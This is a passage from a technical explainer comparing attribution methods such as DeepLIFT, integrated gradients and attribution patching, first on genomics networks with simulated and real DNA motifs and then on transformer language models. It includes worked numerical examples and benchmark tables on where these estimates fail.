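With gradient-times-input, the totals jumped at a match score of about 7 and then differed little between stronger and weaker matches. Guided backpropagation, also multiplied by the differences, did the same. Both methods also gave much larger totals than integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, whose totals rose more gradually, so weak matches could look far too important. One sequence contained CAGTTG by chance, one letter away from TAL1's CAGATG.

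Shrikumar and colleagues attribute the sudden rise to thresholds, as in the ReLU with a bias of −10. Suppose a motif detector outputs ReLU(s − 7), where the match score s is 0 on the reference. Gradient-times-input then gives a strong match (s = 10) only 1.4 times the importance of a barely detected one (s = 7.1), whereas the Rescale rule gives it 30 times the importance. DNA letters can't change by arbitrarily small amounts, so the discontinuity appears as a jump in importance between similar sequences.

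The network benefits from learning thresholds because GATAA also occurs by chance in the background. The probability of finding it at any given position is 0.2 × 0.3⁴ = 0.0016, or about 0.3 occurrences per sequence. A detector that responded to all of them would often report GATA1 where nobody had inserted it.

### When the label requires both motifs

In the task that required both motifs, integrated gradients, the Rescale rule and gradient-times-input sometimes missed TAL1. They gave zero or negative total credit to some TAL1 matches with scores above 7, even though the sequences contained both motifs. Neither motif is enough alone, so the task resembles the example of taking the smaller of two inputs, where the Rescale rule and integrated gradients also gave one input no credit.

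Using the RevealCancel rule on the fully connected layer corrected the error. Using it on the convolutional layers as well added noise, so the best combination kept the Rescale rule there. Guided backpropagation didn't miss any strong TAL1 matches either, but it gave TAL1 positive scores in the GATA1 task. It also didn't give the motifs higher scores when both were present, although only the pair produced a positive label.

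RevealCancel's scores fell into tiers because copies of TAL1 in the same sequence shared the credit. A low score for one copy can therefore mean that the sequence contains other copies, not that the match is weak.

In a simulation of this kind, the inserted motifs determine the labels, but the network may still have learned something else. If a method highlights a random stretch, either the method or the network could be at fault. Comparisons between methods are more reliable because all of them explained the same network. The simulation doesn't show how often thresholds distort scores in real DNA, because real sequences are not independent random letters with a few motifs inserted. *Towards More Realistic Simulated Datasets for Benchmarking Deep Learning Models* (Prakash, Shrikumar and Kundaje, 2023), co-written by two of the three developers of DeepLIFT, addresses this limitation.

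Researchers still use simple simulations. *BaGGLS* (2025) trains five small networks on 35,000 random sequences with inserted motifs, then tests whether a statistical model can recover the known interaction between motifs from noisy integrated gradients scores. *inMOTIFin* (2025), a program for generating such sequences, includes an example with a network that detects GATA and TAL motifs.

### Current genomics models and their references

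DeepLIFT is now a common way to explain networks trained on real DNA. ChromBPNet (Pampari, Shcherbina and colleagues, 2025) predicts how accessible a stretch of DNA is to proteins in a given type of cell. Pampari and colleagues first applied DeepLIFT to a network without ChromBPNet's correction for the laboratory enzyme, using 30,000 accessible regions from a leukaemia cell line. They grouped the high-scoring stretches and recovered several known motifs, including a combined GATA-TAL motif.

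Those scores explained the total signal in each region. Scores for the shape of the signal also highlighted patterns that matched no known protein but resembled the preferences of the enzyme used in the experiment, revealing that the network had learned a measurement artefact. Pampari and colleagues then trained a separate model of these preferences to remove the enzyme's influence.

*MORC3 represses a tandem repeat enhancer to regulate interferon* and *Multiscale footprints reveal the organization of cis-regulatory elements* both use 20 shuffled copies of each sequence as references. This is also the default for the *deep lift shap* function in tangermeme, a software package for genomics networks. The shuffling preserves how often each pair of neighbouring letters occurs but breaks up the motifs. As *UniChrom* explains, a difference in the prediction then reflects the loss of specific patterns,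 not a change in the general mix of letters.

*EssTFNet* instead uses background letter frequencies, as the 2017 simulation did. Networks that take a person's genetic variants as input can use the average value of each variant as the reference, as *Multimodal deep learning enhances genomic risk prediction for cardiometabolic diseases* does. According to *Deep Learning and Explainable AI* (2025), there is no consensus on how to choose a reference.

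Later tools have changed the rule more than the references. According to Captum's description, its DeepLIFT code supports only the Rescale rule, and *Tutorial A3 Deep LIFT SHAP* says that tangermeme's version is based on Captum's. Users of these tools therefore don't get the combination of rules that did best in the simulation, and their scores may miss a motif that matters only together with another.

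### Simulated mutations and measured binding

The main alternative is in silico mutagenesis, which replaces each letter in turn with each of the other three and records how the prediction changes. It needs no reference or gradient, but it takes three extra runs per letter, or 6,342 for ChromBPNet's input of 2,114 letters. Researchers can reduce the number of runs by limiting the method to a short window. *Identifying severe COVID-19 risk variants modulating enhancer reporter activity in lung cells* applies it to windows of 170 letters to explain AlphaGenome, which the paper runs on inputs of about a million letters.

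In *Sequence-based modeling of low-affinity transcription factor–DNA binding through deep learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared these approaches on laboratory measurements of how strongly eight pairs of fruit fly proteins bind to 14-letter DNA sequences. For one pair, they trained networks with different settings but almost equal accuracy. Gradient-times-input and DeepLIFT occasionally gave negative scores to letters in TGATTTAT, the pair's preferred pattern, while simulated mutations consistently highlighted the pattern. On 105 strongly binding sequences, scores from simulated mutations also agreed better across settings than those from SHAP or gradient-times-input.

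Explanations that are stable across networks aren't necessarily faithful to each one, because, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, differently trained networks may differ internally, and accurate explanations should then differ too. The short sequences also suit simulated mutations, because each should contain only one binding site. In longer DNA, a second site can compensate for the loss of the first, so mutating either one alone may have little effect, as in the capped sum at (1, 1).

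The networks' predictions also agreed with an earlier experiment on fruit fly embryos. Replacing three weak binding sites with stronger ones had allowed other proteins to bind there, and the network for one of those proteins predicted stronger binding to the altered DNA. This supports the network's predictions but doesn't directly test the attributions.

Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, used a language model to survey 3,575 genomics papers and found that 86 percent used a single explanation method and only 2.81 percent tested their attributions in a laboratory. They then compared five methods on networks that predict where five proteins bind. The average rank correlation between any two methods was below 0.4.

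DeepLIFT and integrated gradients agreed best on the 20 highest-scoring positions, with an overlap of 0.494. Zhou and colleagues measured overlap as the number of shared positions divided by the number that either method selected. If both methods select 20 positions and share 13, the overlap is 13/27 = 0.48, so 0.494 is compatible with agreement on about two thirds of each method's 20 positions, although Zhou and colleagues interpret it as agreement on fewer than half.

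### Motifs that a network does not need

Zhou and colleagues also measured how well the highest-scoring stretch overlapped the known binding site. All the methods did reasonably well for the protein CTCF, did worse for GATA1 and MAX, and almost completely failed for SP1 and TBP. In *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors*, Han and Kim (2026) repeated the test with integrated gradients on their own networks and corrected each result for the overlap expected by chance. They also compared each network with simple models that only count short words in the sequence. The last column shows the network's lead over the best of these models on an accuracy scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

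| Protein | Overlap with the site | Expected by chance | Corrected overlap | Lead over word counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTCF | 0.586 | 0.070 | 0.555 | 0.319 |
| GATA1 | 0.502 | 0.044 | 0.479 | 0.240 |
| MAX | 0.339 | 0.036 | 0.314 | 0.202 |
| TBP | 0.013 | 0.053 | −0.042 | 0.095 |
| SP1 | 0.009 | 0.048 | −0.041 | 0.094 |

The correction changes little here, since the uncorrected values already separate GATA1 from the two failures. The last column is more informative. For TBP and SP1, word counts do almost as well as the network, so the network may not have needed the motif. Han and Kim conclude that the attributions missed the motif because the networks didn't use it. The TBP network even gave random sequences a higher average score, 0.983, than real binding sites, 0.745. This isn't decisive on its own, because the MAX network also scored random sequences highly, at 0.861, and its motif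 was still recovered.

The results also varied between training runs. Over five runs for GATA1, the corrected overlap ranged from 0.27 to 0.49 while the network's accuracy hardly changed.

A further problem with tests that delete letters is that they usually replace them with N, the symbol for an unknown letter, which may not remove evidence as assumed. Han and Kim found that masking a quarter of the sequence raised the CTCF network's average score from 0.676 to 0.767, and masking all of it still left a score of 0.596. The Ns evidently acted as evidence for binding, so the test could not show which letters had mattered.

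### Scores that do not add up

Software errors can also bring back the faults that DeepLIFT was designed to avoid. Schreiber (2026) reports in *Tangermeme* that common programs look up each layer in a list of nonlinear operations. If a layer is missing from the list, or the model reuses the same activation layer, the program can produce wrong scores without a warning. For a missing layer, the program uses the ordinary slope, and the scores no longer add up to the difference in output.

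tangermeme's *Attribution Trickiness and DeepLiftShap Implementations* demonstrates the error on a network that predicts binding by GATA2, a relative of GATA1. The network has 1,000 outputs for the shape of the signal, which a custom layer combines into one number. With that layer missing from the list, the total score for a sequence containing the strong motif AGATAAG was off by 0.66 to 1.40, depending on the reference. Adding the layer reduced the error to less than a millionth. The motif stood out in both cases, but its scores were much too high before the correction.

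With the weaker motif GATAA, the error changed the conclusion. The faulty scores highlighted the motif, but the highlighting disappeared once the layer was on the list. The predicted signal was also nearly flat, so the network had hardly responded to the motif. The error resembles the overrated weak matches in the simulation, and a scientist who looked only at the heat map could easily mistake the highlighted motif for a discovery.

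Checking completeness catches this error. tangermeme warns users when the total is off by more than 0.001. According to its documentation, errors regularly above 0.01 suggest a missing layer, while smaller ones usually come from rounding. Captum gave no warning in the documented test, though its current code covers more operations.

The check also has to come before the multipliers are adjusted. Genomics programs usually adjust them because one letter's presence excludes the other three, and the adjusted scores need not add up to the difference in output. Captum ran its check after this adjustment and reported errors of 2.3 to 3.8 for correct scores.

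## Language models: saturated attention and the estimation of internal effects

Language model researchers often want to know which internal parts, rather than which inputs, produced an output. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. In every layer, attention heads copy information between positions in the text, and a block of ordinary units, called the MLP, processes each position separately. Each head and MLP adds its output to the residual stream, so it can affect every later layer.

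### Activation patching and its estimate

Activation patching measures the effect of one part of a model by experiment. It requires two prompts that differ in a controlled way. In a common test called indirect object identification (IOI), the original prompt might be "Tom and Anna went to the park. Tom gave a ball to", which a good model continues with "Anna". The reference prompt swaps the roles of the names, so the right answer becomes "Tom". An experimenter runs the model on the original prompt but replaces one activation with its value from the reference prompt, and the later layers recompute everything that depends on it. The effect is the resulting change in a score M, usually the logit of "Anna" minus the logit of "Tom". If replacing one head's output lowers M from 3 to 1, that head's effect is −2.

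Each replacement takes a separate run. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, calculate that on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test. Attribution patching instead estimates all the effects from one run on each prompt and one backward pass:

estimated effect = (a′ − a) × slope of M with respect to a

Here a is the activation on the original prompt, and a′ is the activation on the reference prompt. If an activation consists of many numbers, the estimate is the sum of the products for each number.

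This is gradient-times-input applied inside the network, with the reference prompt in place of zeros. The first factor compares two runs, as DeepLIFT does, but the second is the slope at a single point, on the original prompt, and doesn't depend on the reference.

Researchers often use activation patching to test only the parts with the largest estimates. Saturation produces estimates that are wrongly close to zero, so the parts they belong to are not tested. This is worse than an estimate that is too high, which only leads to one unnecessary run.

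### Attention over two positions

An attention head scores each position by taking the dot product of a query vector from the current position and a key vector from the position being scored. A softmax turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1. The head's output is the average of the positions' value vectors, weighted by these attention weights.

With only two positions, the softmax weight on the first is sigmoid(s₁ − s₂), where s₁ and s₂ are the positions' scores. Suppose the values are 1 and 0, M is the head's output, and s₂ stays at 0. Then M is sigmoid(s₁). On the original prompt s₁ is 6, so the weight is 0.998 and the slope is only 0.0025. Patching the first key changes s₁ to the score computed with the reference key.

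| Score with the reference key | True effect | Estimate from the slope at 6 | Estimate from the slope at the reference score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | −0.015 | −1.50 |
| −2 | −0.88 | −0.020 | −0.84 |
| −6 | −1.00 | −0.030 | −0.030 |

In the second row, almost all of the head's attention moves away from the first position, but attribution patching estimates only about 2 percent of the effect. Taking the slope at the other end doesn't solve the problem, because it gives three times the true effect in the first row, comes close in the second and fails in the third. So a reference in the first factor alone is not enough. The slope also has to be measured across the range between the two runs, as it is in the Rescale multiplier.

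### Recomputing the attention weights

Kramár and colleagues found this failure in Pythia-12B, a model with 12 billion parameters. Many parts with large true effects had low estimates, especially queries and keys whose replacement greatly changed the attention weights. Their corrected method, AtP\*, computes the new attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network:

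estimated effect = Σ (new weight − old weight) × slope of M with respect to that weight

In the second row of the table, the weight on the first position falls from 0.998 to 0.119, and the weight on the second rises by the same amount. The slopes of M with respect to these weights are the values at the two positions, 1 and 0, so the estimated change in M is −0.88. This estimate is exact because M is a weighted sum of the values. In a real model, the later layers are not linear, so approximating them as linear still introduces errors.

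For queries, the correction combines the reference queries with the original keys, which takes about as much computation as the attention in an ordinary run. Correcting for keys is harder because each key affects the weights at every later position. Recomputing these weights separately for each key would take time proportional to the cube of the prompt's length, but Kramár and colleagues reduced this to the square. The whole correction takes less computation than two ordinary runs.

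Even without saturation, a gradient can miss a part whose direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a neuron raises M by 1 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through a later layer, for a total effect of 0.1. If the gradient-based estimate of the indirect effect is −1, the estimated total is 0. AtP\* therefore also repeats the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time, and averages the absolute values of the results. Blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect gives an estimate of 1, so the average is no longer zero.

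Kramár and colleagues supported this explanation with three neurons that the change had rescued. The neurons' direct effects were 5.35, 12.2 and 0 times their total effects. The first two ratios fit the explanation, but the third neuron had no direct effect to cancel. Two indirect effects may have cancelled each other instead.

### EAP-IG

Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) scores each activation as a′ − a times the average slope of M along the straight line between the two prompts' token vectors. An edge is a connection between two parts of the network, but the same formula works for single parts. Each point sampled on the line requires one backward pass, which covers the whole network.

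If the attention score in the example moves evenly from 6 to −2, the average slope is 0.110 and the score is −0.88, which is correct. But equal steps in the input can produce unequal steps inside the network. Suppose an input t goes from 0 to 1, a hidden unit computes h = t², and the output is y = h². The slope of y with respect to h is 2h, or 2t², which averages 2/3 over the path. Since h rises by 1, its score is 2/3, but y rises by 1. *Matryoshka attribution* calls the formula mathematically incorrect for this reason. A corrected version, conductance, multiplies each slope by the change in h during that step. In the paper's tests, the two versions had almost the same average results, so the error seems to matter little in practice.

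EAP-IG also moves all the activations together, whereas activation patching replaces one and lets only the later layers respond. Because of completeness, integrated gradients on a single activation does approach the true effect as the number of points grows. But this requires separate gradient computations for every part, so it loses the speed of attribution patching.

### RelP

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep the difference a′ − a but replace the slope with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation. Their backward pass differs from the ordinary one in four places:

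- In an attention head, it treats the attention weights as constants, so credit passes only through the values.
- At an activation function f, it uses f(z)/z instead of the slope.
- At a normalisation step, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size, it treats the scaling factor as a constant.
- Where the network multiplies two activations, it gives each factor half its ordinary slope. If both factors are 0 on the reference, this is the same as the symmetric split that Captum uses.

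The comparison with attribution patching used 100 indirect object identification (IOI) prompt pairs and eight models. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with activation patching rose from 0.006 with attribution patching to 0.956 with the new method. The improvement was largest for MLP outputs and the residual stream.

None of these rules uses the reference run, so they don't remove saturation. Many language models use the GELU, a smooth variant of the ReLU that multiplies z by the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If a patch moves z from −3 to 3, the output rises by 3.00. At z = −3 the ratio f(z)/z is 0.00135, so RelP's estimate is 6 × 0.00135 = 0.008. In the attention example, RelP gives the first key no credit because it holds the attention weights constant. Its high correlations therefore probably come from correcting other errors in the gradient,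 such as those at normalisation steps.

Related methods still backpropagate through the queries and keys. AttnLRP halves the slopes of the query-key product and leaves the softmax unchanged. GIM, designed for saturated attention, also halves the scores entering the softmax during the backward pass. In the example, this raises the slope at a score of 6 about ninefold, to 0.023. That slope alone would give an estimate of −0.18 for the second row, still far from −0.88.

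### A second-order correction

The slope is the first term of a longer approximation, and adding the next term should reduce the error. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, use this idea. For a single number that changes by δ,

true effect = slope × δ + ½ × curvature × δ² + remainder

Attribution patching keeps only the first-order term. For an activation with many components, the curvature is a matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian. The second-order correction needs only the curvature in the direction of the patch, which can be computed with a Hessian-vector product instead of the full matrix. One backward pass computes the gradient, and a second differentiates the dot product of the gradient and δ.

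Dividing the size of the second term by the size of the first gives a reliability score. A score near 1 means the correction is about as large as the estimate. In the attention example with a reference score of −2, the first term is −0.020 and the second is −0.079, so the reliability score is about 4.

If the curvature changes by at most L per unit along the patch, the remainder is at most L|δ|³/6. Splitting the patch into K equal steps and correcting each one reduces this bound by a factor of K², because there are K remainders and the bound on each is K³ times smaller. The bound requires a smooth function, and a ReLU has a corner. Its curvature is zero on both sides of the corner, so when a patch moves its input from −1 to 1, the estimate and the correction are both 0, although the output rises by 1.

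| Estimate | Attention, score 6 to −2 | GELU, −3 to 3 | ReLU, −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | −0.02 | −0.07 | 0 |
| RelP | 0 | 0.008 | 0 |
| Second-order correction, one step | −0.10 | −0.63 | 0 |
| Second-order correction, five steps | −0.92 | 3.01 | 0.8 |
| True effect | −0.88 | 3.00 | 1 |

The single-step correction can also be unreliable on a smooth function. On the GELU, it moves the estimate further from the true value because the function curves slightly downwards at −3 before it turns upwards. Taking five steps helps in all three cases, even on the ReLU, where some of the slopes then come from beyond the corner.

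Zhang and Wang tested the correction on models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. They measured the average error on the five attention heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The last column gives results for integrated gradients, applied to one head at a time with ten points.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One step | Five steps | Integrated gradients |
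|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, IOI | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | not run |

On Pythia-410M, the single step more than doubled the error, which can happen when the patch is large. With enough steps, both the correction and integrated gradients should approach the true effect, yet for facts on Gemma-2-2B both still have errors of about 41 percent. Either M changes too abruptly between the sampled points, or the estimates and the measurements differ in some way other than the number of steps.

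The correction can also recover a part that a filter would miss. One head in GPT-2 had the seventh-largest true effect on the IOI task, but attribution patching underestimated the effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th. The reliability score of 1.32 marked the estimate as doubtful, and the correction moved the head up to 12th.

The reliability score is a rough guide. On 3,600 heads and neurons of Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89 percent of the estimates that were off by more than half. But it flagged 40 percent of all estimates, and only 36 percent of those were off by more than half.

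### Does the error arise after the patched part?

Zhang and Wang conclude that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds, not from the patched part's own activation function. This is convincing for attention heads, because a head's output goes straight into the residual stream and any error must arise later.

The evidence for MLP neurons is weaker. They found that the curvature of M with respect to a neuron's input was 2 to 66 times the curvature of the neuron's activation function f, and that the two hardly correlated (r = 0.04). But if the later network turns the neuron's output into M, the chain rule gives

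curvature of M = M″ × f′² + M′ × f″

The neuron's own contribution is M′ × f″, while the comparison used f″ alone. M′, the slope of M with respect to the neuron's output, can vary widely between neurons. The correlation could therefore be close to zero even if all the curvature arose in the neurons themselves.

The correction reduced the error by 56 to 67 percent for patches to a neuron's input, but by only 2 to 7 percent for patches to its output. Zhang and Wang explain the small gain for outputs by saying that the network responds almost linearly to patches made after the activation function. If so, most of the error for a neuron's input comes from its own activation function, just as most of the error for keys in the two-position example comes from the softmax.

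### Correcting an estimate or measuring the effect

On Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, integrated gradients on one head at a time would have taken about 25 days per task on one graphics processor, while the single-step correction took 2.4 to 28.7 hours. On GPT-2, applying the correction only where the reliability score exceeded 0.1 kept 97 percent of the gain with 28 percent of the computation.

The correction needs a second backward pass for each part, whereas activation patching needs one forward pass per part, which usually takes less compute. When the reliability score flags a part, measuring its true effect with activation patching therefore seems better than correcting the estimate.

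Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) take this approach in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*. They measure a sample of parts exactly, take the median error, and add it to all the estimates they haven't checked. This helps because many errors on a single prompt have the same sign. If the sampled errors are −0.01, −0.02, −0.02, −0.03 and −0.5, the correction is −0.02, so the one large error doesn't distort it. They use the remaining measurements on the parts with the largest estimates. On neurons of Gemma-2-9B, with 256 measurements per layer, the remaining error was 17 to 26 percent lower than when the same computing time was used to measure only the parts with the largest estimates.

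Errors also recur across prompts for the same task. Zhang and colleagues learned each head's typical error from some prompts and used it to correct the average effects on others. On a fact-completion task, this reduced the error of the averages by 75 to 79 percent without any measurements on the new prompts. They estimate that within a few thousand prompts, the correction saves as much computation as the initial measurements required.

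A saturated part benefits less on a single prompt because its estimate is close to zero. The method measures only the parts with the largest estimates, so it leaves this one out, and the median shift is usually too small to correct the estimate. The correction learned across prompts can correct it if the part saturates in much the same way each time.

### Estimates that do not match the effects

Attribution patching can fail completely when M is the loss, the error that training reduces. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) trained five copies of a two-layer transformer with about 104,000 parameters to check sequences of brackets, then replaced the activations of each of ten components with their average and compared the resulting change in loss with the estimated change. The correlations were −0.218, −0.194, −0.632, 0.110 and 0.585, so in three of the five copies the estimates tended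 to rank the components backwards. In Pythia-70m, a small language model, the correlation across its six layers was 0.05, and the estimates were 10 to 100 times too small.

McCann attributes the failure to training, which leaves the network near a minimum of the loss, where slopes are small and noisy. At an exact minimum, attribution patching with zeros as the reference would give every head an average effect of 0 on the training data, even if removing the head would ruin the model. To see why, suppose a head's output is multiplied by a number c, which has the same effect as multiplying its output weights by c. At a minimum, the average loss has zero slope with respect to every weight, so its slope with respect to c is also 0 at c = 1. That slope is the average of the head's activation times its gradient, which is attribution patching's estimate apart from the sign. McCann used averages instead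 of zeros as the reference, so the argument applies only approximately. It doesn't apply to scores that training doesn't minimise, such as the difference between two logits.

Integrated gradients, applied to one component at a time, reached correlations above 0.9995 on the small transformers and 0.98 on Pythia-70m. As McCann acknowledges, completeness guarantees that the method reproduces the measured effect, so these figures show only that the calculation was accurate. They aren't independent evidence that the method explains the network.

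The estimates give mixed results in models that control robots. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) studied π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Wulff and Cangelosi altered the instruction, for example by changing "left" to "right", and patched activations from the original run into the altered one. They measured the effect of patching on the error in the predicted movement. The estimates agreed closely with the measured effects in GR00T N1.7 (r = 0.946) but did not correlate significantly with them in π0.5 (r = 0.089).

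The worst discrepancies in π0.5 came from instructions with reversed directions. In four layers the estimates were between 0.0002 and 0.0013, while the measured effects ranged from about −0.05 to −0.35. Wulff and Cangelosi suggest a threshold or saturation as a possible cause but did not test for either. Leaving those instructions out raised the correlation only to 0.097, so if the cause occurs only with reversed directions, it can't be the whole explanation. The estimates were also worst in early layers, where a change passes through more of the network before reaching the output.

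Good agreement in one model therefore doesn't justify trusting the estimates in another. Testing a few layers with activation patching, as Wulff and Cangelosi did, is enough to reveal a failure of this size.

### Which methods lead

*Matryoshka attribution* (September 2026) compares many of these methods on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB). The benchmark ranks the parts of a model by their scores, lets the highest-ranked parts compute normally, and replaces the activations of all the others with those from the reference prompt. The highest-ranked parts form a circuit, a small set that should be able to do the task alone.

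The benchmark's main measure, CPR, is how much of the logit difference a circuit preserves, averaged over circuits of different sizes and scaled so that the full model scores 1. A random ranking scores about 0.25, and scores above 1 are possible. Compactness, which the paper adds, is the share of prompts on which the circuit still gives the right answer the higher logit, averaged so that small circuits count more. The table shows averages over 12 combinations of model and task, for circuits made of attention heads and whole MLPs.

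| Method | CPR | Compactness |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| RelP | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| Integrated gradients, 5 points | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 points | 1.30 | 0.47 |
| Expected gradients | 1.31 | 0.46 |
| GIM | 1.31 | 0.42 |
| AttnLRP | 1.32 | 0.43 |
| Activation patching | 1.15 | 0.41 |
| Matryoshka attribution | 2.06 | 0.48 |

Integrated gradients here uses the EAP-IG formula for individual components. Averaging the slope over ten points instead of using a single slope nearly tripled the CPR. Five points were sometimes too few. On IOI with Qwen2.5-0.5B, five gave 0.25, no better than chance, while ten gave 1.37. Expected gradients matches the ten-point version with a tenth of the computation, because it needs only one random point per pair of prompts. AtP\* made little difference, at least for heads and whole MLPs. In the eight combinations with results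 for both, its CPR and that of the attribution patching version it corrects differed by at most 0.03.

Earlier comparisons used activation patching as the standard to match, but several estimates do better than it on this benchmark. Activation patching replaces one part at a time, so it can assign zero effect to each of two heads when either can compensate for the other, just as removing one input had no effect on the capped sum at (1, 1). The benchmark replaces many parts together. This difference helps explain why GIM does well on it, although Zhang and Wang found GIM less accurate than attribution patching for single heads on 12 of 13 tasks.

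Matryoshka attribution has the best CPR. It trains one score for each part of the model. At each step it picks a random circuit size, mixes reference activations into the parts outside the circuit, and adjusts the scores to preserve the model's answer. With ordinary gradient descent, the first step amounts to a weighted form of integrated gradients. The scores rank parts for a whole task and don't explain the answer to a single prompt.

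Its lead depends on the measure. On compactness, it is almost level with integrated gradients with ten points. When the parts are edges, it clearly leads on CPR, scoring 6.59 against 1.56 for EAP-IG with five points. But EAP-IG has the better compactness, about 0.93 against 0.83. A CPR of 6.59 means that the circuits produce, on average, more than six times the full model's logit difference.

Such large effects are not necessarily better evidence. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) studies methods that learn which directions within an activation to replace. It proves that, to a first approximation, the effects of replacing separate directions add up to the effect of replacing the whole activation. If replacing the whole activation moves the output by 2 and replacing one direction moves it by 3, replacing the rest must move it back by 1. Training that rewards a larger effect favours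 such directions. Training towards the network's own effect instead removed most of the excess. The same concern applies to CPR, because a circuit can raise its score by leaving out parts that oppose the answer. Matryoshka attribution is trained to increase the same logit difference that CPR measures.

The circuit found can depend more on the attribution method than on the task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) applied EAP-IG and RelP to five models and six tasks, keeping the top tenth of the heads and MLPs for each prompt. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23 (shared components divided by all components in either circuit), while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

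Results can also change with the reference prompt. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this choice by looking for patterns that the gradients of the model's weights share across paraphrases of a prompt. On 12 tasks in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M, this method performed about as well as or better than attribution patching and EAP-IG. But without a reference, the scores no longer divide up the difference between two particular outputs.
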